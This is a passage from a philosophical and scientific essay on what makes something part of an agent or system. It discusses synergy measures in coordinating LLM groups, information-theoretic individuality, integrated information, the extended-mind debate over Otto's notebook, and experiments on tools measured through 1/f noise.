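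Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups for each model and prompt. The table shows how often they won.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The theory-of-mind prompt produced the most wins in only one of the four models. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often got stuck in a loop. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it looked for a whole number between them, without accounting for the other players having changed their guesses too. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

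These results also raise doubts about I₃ as a sign of successful coordination. In pooled tests, I₃ was significant for the smallest Llama model, whose groups nearly always lost, but not for Qwen3, whose groups won more than half their games. The small model's groups mostly swung between too high and too low. A group that does this regularly is easy to predict, which may explain why I₃ was significant even though these groups did badly at the task.

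Riedl's experiment examines how players who have to work as a group come to complement one another. Riedl doesn't claim that ten players do better than one. A single player who could name the sum directly would need at most nine guesses to find any number from 0 to 500, by halving the range each time. Riedl also says that synergy doesn't imply human-like thought or consciousness, that the measures show the order of events in time but not what causes what, and that one simple game can't show how teams of models behave in general. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may play differently.

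A more direct test of coordination would be to replace one player with one who always guesses 50, and see whether the others make up for it. Even the mechanical players would coordinate to some degree, since they would lower their guesses when told that the sum was too high. But they would do it badly, because they would all lower their guesses by the same amount and usually overshoot.

### Whether synergy is the right thing to measure

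Riedl and Rosas want researchers to call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for a task. They complain that AI researchers use "synergy" for several things, including interactions between the components of one model, the gains from combining several models, and the benefits of giving a person an AI assistant. They argue that nobody can compare or properly dispute such claims without a common definition.

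Riedl and Rosas respond to the objection that simpler statistics would be enough. They say these statistics are often useful but do not separate synergy from redundancy. Another possible objection is that a network, a team of models and a person with an assistant have little in common. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ, but they think the same patterns of information may occur in all three, and they offer predictions to test this.

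An experiment on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another, provides some evidence for measures of synergy. Researchers ranked the heads by how much synergy they had with other heads. Switching off the synergistic heads damaged the model's performance on complex tasks more than switching off the redundant ones. Synergy therefore seems to identify components that matter for performance. But the researchers could show this only by interfering with the model, and Riedl and Rosas themselves warn that a pattern of synergy in observed behaviour doesn't reveal its cause.

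Riedl and Rosas's discussion of people and AI assistants shows that synergy doesn't require mutual adjustment. In the study they describe, people using an assistant got better even at questions the assistant couldn't answer alone. That improvement couldn't have come from the assistant's own answers, and on the hardest of these questions people alone knew little either. Riedl and Rosas conclude that most of the remaining improvement was synergy. They also count it as synergy when the assistant helps a person produce an answer the person half knew, since the person didn't produce it alone. But they find that the gains came from people adapting to the assistant, not the other way round. By the coordination criterion, an assistant that never adjusts to its user is more like the staircase in the example of Ana and Ben's sofa than like Ana or Ben.

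Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to calculate redundancy. They recommend giving reasons for these choices and checking whether the results hold under different ones. This is sensible advice for studying a system with known parts, but it doesn't explain how to find out which parts belong to the system.

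### Searching for the unit

One way to find a system's boundary would be to try every possible one. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* elements into a system and its environment. Each element can go on either side, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities, minus the two that put everything on one side. Three elements allow 6 divisions, ten allow 1,022, and 43 allow almost nine trillion. The search would also need a score that is highest when the boundary is in the right place.

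Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose scores based on the idea that an individual carries information from its past into its future. They don't require it to have a membrane or to reproduce, so a colony or even a culture could qualify. If S and E are the current states of the system and its environment, and S′ is the system's next state, their three scores are

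organismal individuality = I(S′; S)

colonial individuality = I(S′; S | E)

environmental determination = I(S′; E | S).

The organismal score measures how well the system's past predicts its future. It includes information that the environment also has, since a well-adapted organism reflects its surroundings. The colonial score excludes information already available from the environment's past, but includes synergy between system and environment. Here Krakauer and colleagues have in mind microbes that regulate themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings. The third score measures how much the environment adds to our knowledge of the system's future.

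Four simple lamps show how the scores differ. We can suppose that each lamp is equally likely to be on or off.

| How the lamp behaves | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays as it was | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| It copies a sensor whose reading changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| It copies a sensor whose reading never changes | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| It switches over whenever someone presses a button, which happens half the time at random | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

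The lamp with the button follows the same rule as the staircase light, because its next state depends on its present state and the button together. It gets the highest possible colonial score for a lamp, though it regulates nothing.

The scores are even less helpful for finding a boundary. Two unrelated lamps that never change state have an organismal score of 2 bits when treated as one system, which is higher than either lamp's score alone. Krakauer and colleagues prove that the organismal and colonial scores never fall as a system gets larger, so leaving something out can never raise them. They say that a precise boundary would require a penalty for size, but don't propose a particular one.

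Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, simulated evolving species whose chances of reproducing depend on which other species are present. They calculated organismal scores for 10,000 combinations of species at each group size, then adjusted the scores for group size. If we adjust the lamps' score by dividing it by the number of lamps, two unrelated lamps score the same as one, so a group scores higher only if its members' histories help to predict one another.

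When mutations were rare, groups of five or six species had the highest average scores. As mutations became more frequent, the best size fell to three and then to a single species, until no stable populations were left. The simulation had no rule that rewarded groups as such, so this is good evidence that lasting groups can form without one. But the scores are averaged by group size, so we can't tell from them which species belong together. A stricter penalty for size would also have favoured smaller groups.

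### A border around the middle of an animal

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) uses a score, Φ (phi), that can fall when we add something irrelevant. Φ comes from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. To calculate it for a set of elements, we work out how the present state of the elements, singly and in combination, limits what their previous and next states could be. We then cut the connections from one part of the set to the rest and measure how much these limits change. Φ is the change caused by the cut that alters them least. If some cut changes nothing, Φ is zero and the set is not a unit. A set has a causal border if adding or removing any element would lower its Φ.

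Two unrelated lamps have a Φ of zero because there is no connection between them to cut. Φ is also zero if one part of a set influences the rest but is not influenced in return. Φ is therefore stricter than Biehl's test, under which rain and the notebook cover it warps would form a single entity.

Albantakis and colleagues apply the method to a simulated animal that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others, with 97.7% accuracy. It has two sensors, two motors, and three internal elements that all influence one another. The sensors send signals inwards but receive none, and the motors receive signals but send none back. Any set that includes a sensor or a motor along with the internal elements therefore has a Φ of zero, so the boundary encloses only the three internal elements. Albantakis and colleagues accept that this technically makes the sensors and motors part of the environment.

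The border also depends on the level of detail. The researchers built the animal from 72 simple logic gates, 43 of which make up the three internal elements. Treating each element as a single unit gives a higher Φ than treating the 43 gates separately, because the least damaging cut then disrupts more of the relations inside the system. But they couldn't check every set of gates or every way of grouping them, and they say some smaller set or intermediate grouping might have an even higher Φ.

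Leaving out the sensors and motors is a serious drawback of this precise border, since the animal couldn't catch anything without them. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, count them as part of similar animals from the start. The sensors and motors do influence each other, but through the outside world. When the motors move the animal to the left, its sensors register something different, and this affects where it moves next. The calculation of Φ misses this loop because it holds everything outside the set fixed.

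Φ also doesn't depend on the task. If the experimenters suddenly rewarded the animal for catching the blocks it now avoids, it would fail nearly every time, but its Φ and border for any given internal state would be the same as before. We could therefore use Φ to find a unit without learning what the unit is for, or whether it is for anything. Requiring influence in both directions may not exclude the rock whose outer layer formed a Markov blanket, since neighbouring parts of a rock warm and cool each other.

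### Synergy without a goal, and coordination without synergy

The two switches of the staircase light have the most synergy that two switches can have about a light, because the wiring makes the effect of one switch depend on the position of the other. But the light has no goal, and neither switch adjusts to the other. If the top switch jams, the bottom one stays where it is.

Now suppose two flatmates both want the stairs lit at all times, and whenever somebody flips one switch, one of them flips the other. They coordinate perfectly, so the light is always on. But a light that never changes has zero entropy, so the switches can't provide any information about it, and their synergy falls to zero from the full bit they had when people flipped them at random. The method Scholz and Schöner used for movements would do better here, because the switches still vary and none of that variation affects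 the light.

Redundancy can hide coordination too. When eight rowers pull in time, each rower's stroke carries much the same information about when the next stroke will come, so the crew will have little synergy and probably a whole-system score far below zero. Eight rowing machines driven by a single motor would give similar results. We can distinguish the two by briefly holding back one rower or machine, because a good crew will adjust so that the rower can get back in time, while the other seven machines will carry on as before.

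## External notes as part of an agent

Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook holds one of his beliefs, and even that it is part of him. This is a hard case for a criterion based on mutual adjustment. A rower who falls out of time works to get back in, but if rain smudges a page of the notebook, only Otto can compensate.

### From Inga's memory to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers compare Otto with Inga, who hears about the same exhibition but has an ordinary memory. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Their argument has four premises.

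1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address.
2. The stored address counted as a belief because of its role. It was available when she needed it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, it led her to 53rd Street.
3. The address in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. Whether information is inside or outside the skin makes no difference in itself.

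It follows that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that the notebook held this belief.

Denying the first premise would mean that Inga loses most of her beliefs whenever she falls asleep. Clark and Chalmers support the fourth premise with their example of pressing a button to turn a shape on a screen, as players do in the computer game Tetris. Mentally turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, whereas choosing and pressing the button takes about 300. Players often press it to find out whether the shape fits a gap, which they would otherwise have to work out in their heads.

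Clark and Chalmers dismiss as shallow several other differences that an opponent might point out between Inga and Otto. A thief could take Otto's notebook, and he can't read it in the dark. But a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and she can't recall much when she is drunk. Otto may take longer to find an address, but so would Inga's friend Lucy, whose brain retrieves memories poorly and who still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

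Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, while Otto walks to 53rd. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside their bodies differs.

Opponents can reply that Otto believes only that his notebook holds the address. Clark and Chalmers think this adds a needless step, because we don't explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory, and Otto relies on his notebook as constantly as she relies on her memory.

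When Otto loses the notebook, he searches for it because he believes it contains his addresses, and we can't explain the search without that belief. But Inga has beliefs about her memory too. If she can't recall the street, she may wait because she expects it to come to her. For both of them, the extra step of citing a belief about the notebook or memory is sometimes necessary but usually isn't, so it doesn't separate the two cases as clearly as opponents need.

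### Four conditions and a telephone

Clark and Chalmers don't think that just any writing can hold a belief. They say that Otto's case is clear because it has four features:

- reliable availability: when the notebook might be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it
- ready access: he can get the information without difficulty
- automatic endorsement: he accepts what he finds there without question
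- past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information earlier, and it is in the notebook because he did.

A guidebook that he consults once lacks the first feature, and for most people the internet lacks several. But in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory could hold the other's beliefs, and a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their own favourite meals.

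They are unsure about the fourth condition, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception, without consciously accepting them. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that they can't easily drop or keep this condition. Otto can always ring directory assistance, easily reaches an operator, and trusts whatever number the operator gives him. Without the fourth condition, he would already believe the correct number of everybody in the directory, which is absurd. With it, an entry in the notebook is a belief only if Otto has consciously accepted it, which happens inside his body. The boundary of the body then seems to matter, and it is more natural to say that Otto's mind uses the notebook than that it includes it.

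The second half of this dilemma is weaker. A belief might require an inner event in its history and still be outside the body now, just as a will is valid only if the person who made it signed it, but can be kept in a solicitor's safe. Rupert accepts that this position is consistent, but he thinks it leaves little reason to prefer extended cognition to what he calls embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on external props that aren't part of it. He points out that we can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, even though that economy wasn't part of the invasion.

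He also argues that internal and external memory are too different to belong to one scientific kind. To follow a conversation, people keep track of what everyone has said. Someone who did this on paper would have to keep writing and turning back pages, and the conversation would break down. This is a reason to doubt philosophers who treat notes as the same sort of thing as the memory we use from moment to moment. But parts of one system don't have to be alike, since the lips and the jaw are different and still compensate for each other.

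### Being connected and being a part

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which Clark says a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a thinker because it is connected to the thinker. Nerves, for example, connect to the muscles they control but aren't part of them. In an abstract that appears in Man Without Qualities' *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), Aizawa says that defenders of extended cognition still underestimate how common even the crudest version of this inference is.

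Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that nobody believes a pencil thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think that it sees a spiral either, yet it is part of a system that does. He and Chalmers wanted to know which kind of coupling makes something part of such a system, and not just something the system uses. He adds that connections matter even for neurons, since it is hard to say what else could make a particular neuron part of one monkey's mind rather than another's.

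The example of nerves and muscles is also a weaker objection than it seems. A nerve isn't part of a muscle, but both are parts of the system that lifts the arm. Similarly, someone who includes the notebook needn't claim that it is part of Otto's brain, only that both belong to a larger system. The coordination criterion would involve the fallacy if any causal link were enough to satisfy it. It requires more than a causal link, but its defenders still have to show that meeting it is enough to make something part of an agent.

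Adams and Aizawa think that a "mark of the cognitive" is missing, a property that makes a process thinking. They propose that thinking must involve symbols with *non-derived content*, which is meaning that doesn't come from convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" refer to a street because English speakers use them that way, but nobody had to agree on what the states of Inga's brain mean. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains and tools process information by different principles, and that tools are too varied for any one science to cover them all along with the brain. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. They allow that thinking could extend beyond the body, but deny that it does.

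Clark answers by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, which they can read later. The pictures contain only conventional writing, but we would surely count them as part of the Martians' memory. If so, part of a mind can have only conventional content, provided that other parts can interpret it. Adams and Aizawa could reply that the Martians think only when they read the pictures. But that would exclude the stored pictures from the Martians' minds, and it is hard to see why something in a Martian's head that guides its actions shouldn't count as part of its mind.

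This dispute may matter less for the boundary of an agent than it seems. Otto's hand doesn't think and has no content of either kind, but it is part of the agent that writes the entries. The notebook could be part of the agent in the same way, even if nothing that happens in it is thinking.

### Working together across many tasks

In *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, Rupert looks for the mark of the cognitive in whole systems rather than in individual processes. He argues that a process is cognitive if it belongs to an integrated set of mechanisms that contribute in a distinctive way to intelligent behaviour.

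Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, gives two reasons to expect that this system lies inside the skin. First, psychologists find stable patterns when they test the same people with different materials, which would be hard to explain unless each person contained at least one integrated system. Second, that system and its interactions with the outside world seem to explain how people use notes and tools, so adding a second system made up of the person and the tools would explain nothing further. Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity, but they want fewer steps in each explanation rather than fewer systems.

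He doesn't rule out an extended system, provided that the same thing holds it together as holds the inner one together. To find out what does, he proposes a measure that ignores where a mechanism is. In outline, it works like this:

1. List the mechanisms that have contributed distinctively to a person's intelligent behaviour, and form every possible group of two or more.
2. For each kind of task, divide each group in two in every possible way. Calculate how probable it is that one side contributes, given that the other side does.
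3. Rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
4. Count how often each mechanism appears above the gap.
5. Rank the mechanisms by this count and look for another gap. Those above it make up the cognitive system.

The number of probabilities grows quickly. Four mechanisms and one task already give 50 probabilities: 12 from pairs, 24 from groups of three and 14 from the whole group.

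To apply the measure to Otto, suppose there are only three candidates: his eyesight, his understanding of language, and his notebook. He performs twelve kinds of task, and eyesight and language always contribute to all of them. He uses the notebook for only two, finding addresses and keeping appointments, and he uses it on 90% of those occasions. If we consider only pairs, the probabilities for each task are as follows.

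| Probability that this contributes | Each of the two notebook tasks | Each of the ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight, given language | 100% | 100% |
| Language, given eyesight | 100% | 100% |
| Notebook, given eyesight | 90% | 0% |
| Notebook, given language | 90% | 0% |
| Eyesight, given notebook | 100% | Undefined |
| Language, given notebook | 100% | Undefined |

The gap lies between 90% and zero. The notebook appears above the gap four times for each of two tasks, so its count is 8. Eyesight also appears four times for each of those tasks, and twice for each of the other ten, so its count is 28. Language also has a count of 28, so the notebook falls well short of both. But if Otto used the notebook just as often for all twelve tasks, all three would have a count of 48.

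Whether Otto's notebook counts as part of him therefore depends on how he uses it. Rupert expects single-purpose tools to fail the test, though he allows that a phone might pass if its owner uses it for enough different things. Clark and Chalmers describe Otto as consulting his notebook constantly and in all sorts of situations, so the notebook might pass too.

Whether Otto's notebook is part of the agent also depends on what counts as one mechanism. The page with the museum's address contributes to very few of Otto's actions, so it would score low by itself, but Inga's memory of the address would score no higher. A fair comparison is between the whole notebook and her whole memory, or between one page and one memory.

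Rupert's measure identifies what a person brings to most tasks. Unlike the coordination criterion, which identifies what works together on a particular task, it doesn't require mechanisms to affect each other. Rupert compares such mechanisms to two people, Pat and Terry, who tend to give to the same charity without influencing each other. If Otto wears glasses, they would presumably score well because they contribute to almost everything he does by sight, even though they never adjust to anything. A taxi driver who takes him to the museum adjusts to him a great deal but would score badly, because the driver contributes to only one of his tasks.

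### Holding a belief and belonging to the agent

Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs, and they infer from this that it is part of the agent who walks to the museum. A person's stored beliefs help make him who he is, they argue, so if some of Otto's are in his notebook, Otto extends beyond his skin. They think the only consistent way to resist this conclusion is to reduce a person to whatever is passing through his mind at the moment. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

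But something can satisfy either description without the other. Otto's hand is part of the agent but holds no beliefs. Inga may believe that Oslo has a town hall even if this never matters to anything she does. The belief is certainly hers, but it doesn't adjust to anything to pursue any task, so coordination can't be what makes it hers.

According to Rupert, Clark himself has sometimes resisted the idea of an extended self, partly because of concerns about agency and moral responsibility. If Otto looked up a rival's address in his notebook and went there to break the windows, we would blame Otto, and it would be odd to blame the notebook even a little. But we wouldn't blame his hand either, so this doesn't show that the notebook lies outside the agent.

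The coordination criterion can help us decide whether keeping and reading notes is part of how an agent pursues a task, but we can't use it to decide whether a sentence on a page is a belief.

### Five kinds of notes

How well notes and people coordinate depends on who writes the notes, who reads them, and whether anybody corrects them.

| Notes | Clark and Chalmers's conditions | Do notes and person adjust to each other? | For which task? |
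|---|---|---|---|
| A notebook that one person writes, reads and corrects | All four | Yes, over weeks or months | Getting around the city |
| A forged entry in it | All but past endorsement | Only if he checks and corrects it | Reaching the museum |
| A notebook that two people share | All four for a person's own entries | Yes, if each reads and updates the other's entries | Keeping the household supplied |
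| A public encyclopedia | Neither the first nor the fourth | Not with an ordinary reader | Keeping an article accurate, for its editors |
| A diary that nobody reopens | Past endorsement, but not the first | Only while its owner is writing | Working out what she thinks |

Suppose the museum moves. When Otto hears about it, he replaces the old address in his notebook, and he follows the new entry to a different street. As his memory gets worse, he writes longer entries. If he wanted to visit friends instead of museums, he would write down other addresses. Over several months, the notebook's contents and Otto's behaviour adjust to each other in ways that help him get around and that depend on where he wants to go. Admittedly, Otto makes every change to the page himself, much as the pilots do with the cockpit's speed card and pointers, whereas Inga's brain can strengthen a memory while she sleeps.

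During a single walk, the page doesn't change, and Inga's memory of the address needn't change either, because other parts of her brain do the adjusting. If staying the same excludes the page from the system that gets Otto to the museum, it seems to exclude her memory from the system that gets her there. The page and the memory therefore have the same status for the short task, and for the longer one it is reasonable to include the notebook.

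Suppose a prankster changes "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a tampered entry, but they don't give a definite answer. For the task of reaching the museum, the prankster works against Otto, like an opponent at chess. If Otto asks somebody on 51st Street, finds the museum and corrects the page, he and the notebook recover together. If he trusts the page and concludes that the museum is gone, nothing compensates for the forgery. Automatically endorsing an entry helps to make it a belief but makes coordination worse, so Otto would reach the museum more reliably if he sometimes doubted his notes.

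When two people share a notebook, they can adjust to each other through it. Suppose Otto and his sister keep a shopping list in one. When she buys milk, she crosses it off, and he doesn't buy any. When she is ill, the items stay on the list and he buys them. The two of them and their list form a coordinated system for keeping the kitchen stocked. Being part of this system doesn't make her entries his beliefs. If she writes her dentist's number at the back and he never looks at it, he has no belief about the number. If they use opposite ends of the notebook and never read each other's notes, they don't coordinate with each other through it, though each may coordinate with their own half.

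An encyclopedia helps Otto much as the street signs do. He adjusts to its contents, but nothing that happens to him changes them. If he forgets more, the articles don't become simpler. The encyclopedia's editors, by contrast, coordinate with one another and with the text to keep it accurate. When someone vandalises the article on the museum, one editor restores it, and when the museum moves, another updates it. If Otto corrects a mistake, he joins them in that task for a few minutes, but this doesn't make the whole encyclopedia part of him.

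A diary that nobody reopens has the reverse problem. Its contents change with its owner's life but don't affect what she does afterwards. While she is writing, however, she may notice from a clumsy sentence that she doesn't mean what it says. She then rewrites it, and the new sentence leads her to another. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing, developing her ideas as she goes. During that task, the writer and the page adjust closely to each other, but only for an hour.

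### Does coordination link everything?

On his way to the museum, Otto stumbles while crossing a street. A driver brakes, and Otto hurries out of the way. Because they adjust to each other, Otto is more likely to reach the museum. If that makes the driver part of the agent, the mechanic who repaired the brakes and the people who painted the crossing may be part of it too, and the same reasoning would soon extend the agent to most of the city.

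Theories of extended minds face a similar difficulty. Rupert warns that if relations to the environment were enough to form a single system, there might be only one, because everything is related to everything else. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, report a worry among philosophers of knowledge that people would come to know far too much. For example, Otto would know every number he could get by calling directory assistance. The coordination criterion excludes the directory without appealing to consciousness, since its numbers don't change with anything Otto does. The operator does adjust to him, for instance by asking him to spell a name, but only for the length of a call.

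The coordination criterion can also exclude the driver. He would have braked the same way if Otto had been going to the park, so his response doesn't depend on whether Otto reaches the museum. He and Otto coordinate to avoid a collision, so they are a system only for that task. The mechanic is easier to exclude, because Otto's stumble doesn't affect what the mechanic does. Long chains of influence usually break like this once we keep the task fixed. But if a taxi driver is taking Otto to the museum and a street is closed, she chooses another route to the museum, and she would choose a different one to the park. She and Otto therefore form a coordinated system for the length of the ride, which seems the right result.

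This reply works best for narrowly defined tasks. If the task is to reach the museum *uninjured*, the first driver's braking contributes to it, so he is part of the system again, at least during the crossing. If the task is to stay healthy for ten years, the system may include doctors, pharmacists and Otto's sister. That is plausible, since many people do work together to keep someone healthy, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are all parts of Otto.

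We could also say that the doctors belong to the system to a lesser degree. Hutchins, whom Rupert quotes, suggests that a cognitive system ends where the density of interaction drops steeply. Otto consults his notebook dozens of times a day and his doctor twice a year. But frequency is a poor guide to coordination. Otto may look at the sky more often than at his notebook, and a nurse who comes only when he has fallen may compensate for a larger disturbance than either. A better measure is how much of a disturbance each part can compensate for. This may not drop steeply at any point either, in which case we can rank the parts but can't draw a sharp boundary.

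Neither reply explains why the notebook seems to belong to Otto more than the taxi driver does. Persistence helps explain this, since Otto will still have the notebook tomorrow, while the driver will have other passengers. Clark and Chalmers would resist making persistence a strict requirement. They imagine people plugging modules for extra short-term memory into their brains, and hold that a module would be part of a person's thinking from the moment it was connected. That seems right for the task the person is doing at the time. But if she returns the module after an hour, we have little reason to say she has lost a part of herself.

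Persistence isn't enough by itself either, since directory assistance may be available to Otto all his life. Rupert's requirement that a mechanism contribute to many kinds of task is stricter, and it can be combined with the coordination criterion. Coordination would determine what belongs to a system for a given task, and persistence across tasks would determine what belongs to Otto as a lasting agent. The taxi driver passes only the coordination test. A notebook that Otto has corrected for years and uses for nearly everything could pass both. His glasses would pass only the persistence test, because they help him in almost every task but never adjust, so counting them as part of him would require a reason other than coordination.

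## Experiments on tools and trails as parts of a system

Otto looks through his glasses all day without noticing them. The physicist Niels Bohr gave a similar example of a person feeling her way around a dark room with a stick. If she holds the stick loosely, she feels it as an object in her hand, but if she grips it firmly, she stops noticing it and seems to feel the walls and furniture directly, at its far end. He used the example to show that the line between an observer and what she observes can move, even though she is holding the same stick.

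Her impressions don't settle whether the stick has become part of her. A numb foot feels like a foreign object but is still her foot, and many amputees feel a hand they no longer have. A difference between the firm grip and the loose one that other people can observe would help. Since 2010, several groups of researchers have looked for one in how people's hands move while they use tools.

### A computer mouse with a brief fault

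Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) took the idea for *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. When a carpenter is hammering smoothly, she attends to what she is building and hardly notices the hammer. Heidegger called a hammer used this way "ready-to-hand". If the hammer is too heavy, it becomes "unready-to-hand", and she has to think about the hammer as well as the nail.

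In the experiment, six students used a computer mouse to move a pointer on a screen. A second dot, the target, kept moving away from the pointer, and the student had to keep it in or near a small grey circle for a minute while counting backwards by threes. The task was like herding a sheep, because the target never came to rest. About halfway through, the pointer jumped around at random near its correct position for three seconds, then worked normally again. Each student did this six times, while cameras tracked a marker on the hand that held the mouse.

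The researchers wanted to know how the hand's acceleration varied from moment to moment. If each reading is independent of the ones before it, like dice rolls, the variation is called white noise. In 1/*f* noise, also called pink noise, slow variations are stronger than fast ones. The power at a frequency *f* is proportional to 1/*f*, so a ten-second cycle has ten times the power of a one-second cycle. As a result, the readings that follow a high one tend to be slightly high for a long time.

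To measure this, Dotov and colleagues added up the readings into a running total and cut it into blocks of *n* readings. They fitted a straight line to each block and calculated F(*n*), the typical distance between the total and the line. They then repeated this for blocks of other lengths and found the exponent α for which

F(*n*) ∝ *n*^α.

For white noise, α is 0.5, so blocks four times as long stray twice as far from their lines. For 1/*f* noise, α is 1, so they stray four times as far.

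The researchers looked for pink noise, or 1/*f* noise, to distinguish between two kinds of system. In what they call a component-dominant system, each part has a fixed job and passes its result to the next. In an interaction-dominant system, the parts continually change how the others work, over fractions of a second and over much longer periods. In theory, this mixture of fast and slow influences produces pink noise, which we can detect by measuring any one part. If a properly working mouse is part of an interaction-dominant system, α at the hand should be well above 0.5, and it should fall when the mouse develops a fault.

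This is roughly what happened. Before and after the fault, α was clearly above 0.5, and the two periods didn't differ significantly. During the fault, it fell until it was only just distinguishable from 0.5. The researchers had hoped for a complete change to white noise, but they point out that students could still partly control the pointer. The fall may also have been larger than it looks, because they calculated α over five-second stretches, and a three-second fault can fill at most 60% of each one.

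In a second experiment with other students, the fault lasted six seconds and the researchers recorded how fast the students counted. The nine students with usable results counted much more slowly during the fault and recovered afterwards. Two others stopped counting and forgot to start again. Dotov and colleagues infer that the mouse had begun to draw some of the students' attention, and conclude that it had changed from part of the system solving the problem into the problem itself.

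Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017) later used a stronger fault in *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*. People steered worse, but they remembered features of the game that had nothing to do with the task better. This is hard to explain by distraction alone, which would normally make people remember less. It fits Heidegger's idea that we notice a tool's other properties when it stops working.

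However, the attention results don't show that the mouse stopped being part of the system. A pianist with a cramp in her hand has to think about the hand, and would probably count more slowly too, but we wouldn't conclude that the hand had stopped being part of her.

The change in α may have a simpler explanation. The fault consisted of random jumps, and a hand that reacts to random jumps will move more randomly. One could test this by leaving the mouse alone and making the target jump at random for three seconds. If α fell as far as before, we could attribute the fall to the difficulty of following random movements, since the mouse would have worked perfectly throughout.

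### Judging a doorway with a rod

In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* (2021), Favela, Amon and colleagues used a task closer to Bohr's dark room. Undergraduates stood 76 centimetres from a doorway with sliding panels and judged whether they could walk through it without turning their shoulders. The gap ranged from 40 to 75 centimetres in steps of five. Each student judged every width twice by sight and, while blindfolded, twice with a light wooden rod about 120 centimetres long and twice with a device called the Enactive Torch. The Torch measures the distance to whatever it points at and vibrates against the wrist, more strongly for nearer surfaces.

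An earlier paper on the same experiment found that people put the boundary between passable and impassable gaps in much the same place with all three methods. Taken together, the two tools gave more accurate judgements than sight, although people felt less confident when using them. This shows that the tools work, but a tool can work well without being part of its user, so Favela and colleagues looked at how people's hands had moved.

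Favela and colleagues looked for self-similarity, meaning that the movement has a similar statistical pattern over short and long periods, as 1/*f* noise does. They found it with both the rod and the Torch, whatever the width of the gap, the order of the trials or the person's answer. Movements with the Torch varied somewhat more and were less repetitive, which suggests that people explored more freely with it. They conclude that a person with a tool can count as a single cognitive system.

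They argue that single, healthy systems such as hearts and brains tend to be self-similar, so self-similarity is part of the case that a person and a tool form one system too. They don't claim that one form of self-similarity is enough to show this. But they also list social networks and the World Wide Web among self-similar systems, and the pattern at the hand doesn't show how far the system extends. For example, a person's heartbeat is self-similar whether or not she is wearing a hat, so we can't tell from it whether the hat is part of her.

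The students' tools also always worked, so there was no malfunction like the mouse's to compare with normal use. The students did not wave an empty hand in front of the doorway either. If an empty hand moves in the same self-similar way, the pattern is mostly evidence about the person rather than the rod.

### Other sources of the same noise

Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, accept the more basic objection that component-dominant systems can also produce 1/*f* noise. Suppose a player's hand trembles several times a second, her attention drifts over several seconds, and her arm slowly gets tired. The sum of several such influences can look very much like 1/*f* noise, even though none of them affects the others.

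They respond by replacing α with a more demanding measure. α summarises the whole recording with a single exponent, but small and large fluctuations may follow different exponents, in which case the recording is *multifractal*. They argue that this pattern is harder to produce with fixed, separate components. When they reanalysed the recordings from the mouse experiment, the average spread of the exponents was as follows.

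| Part of the trial | Spread of exponents |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.236 |
| During the fault | 0.202 |
| After the fault | 0.199 |

The spread narrowed during the fault, as they had predicted, but unexpectedly stayed narrow afterwards. They suggest that the fault tired the participants. The two measures give different results for the last part of each trial, when the mouse was working perfectly again. Going by α, the mouse had rejoined the system, but going by the spread, it hadn't.

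The table would have the same pattern if the spread simply shrank during every trial. Nie and colleagues found no significant change from the first trial to the sixth, which counts against fatigue or learning over the whole session. But every recorded trial contained a fault, so we can't tell from the data how the spread changes over a minute without one.

*Re-Interpreting Detrended Fluctuation Analyses of Stride-To-Stride Variability in Human Walking* (Dingwell and Cusumano, 2010) proposes a simpler interpretation of similar correlations in people's strides, and a simple interpretation is available for the mouse as well. A player's small errors affect her movements for longer if she lets them drift than if she corrects them immediately. A fault that forces her to make more corrections could therefore reduce α without changing which things belong to the system.

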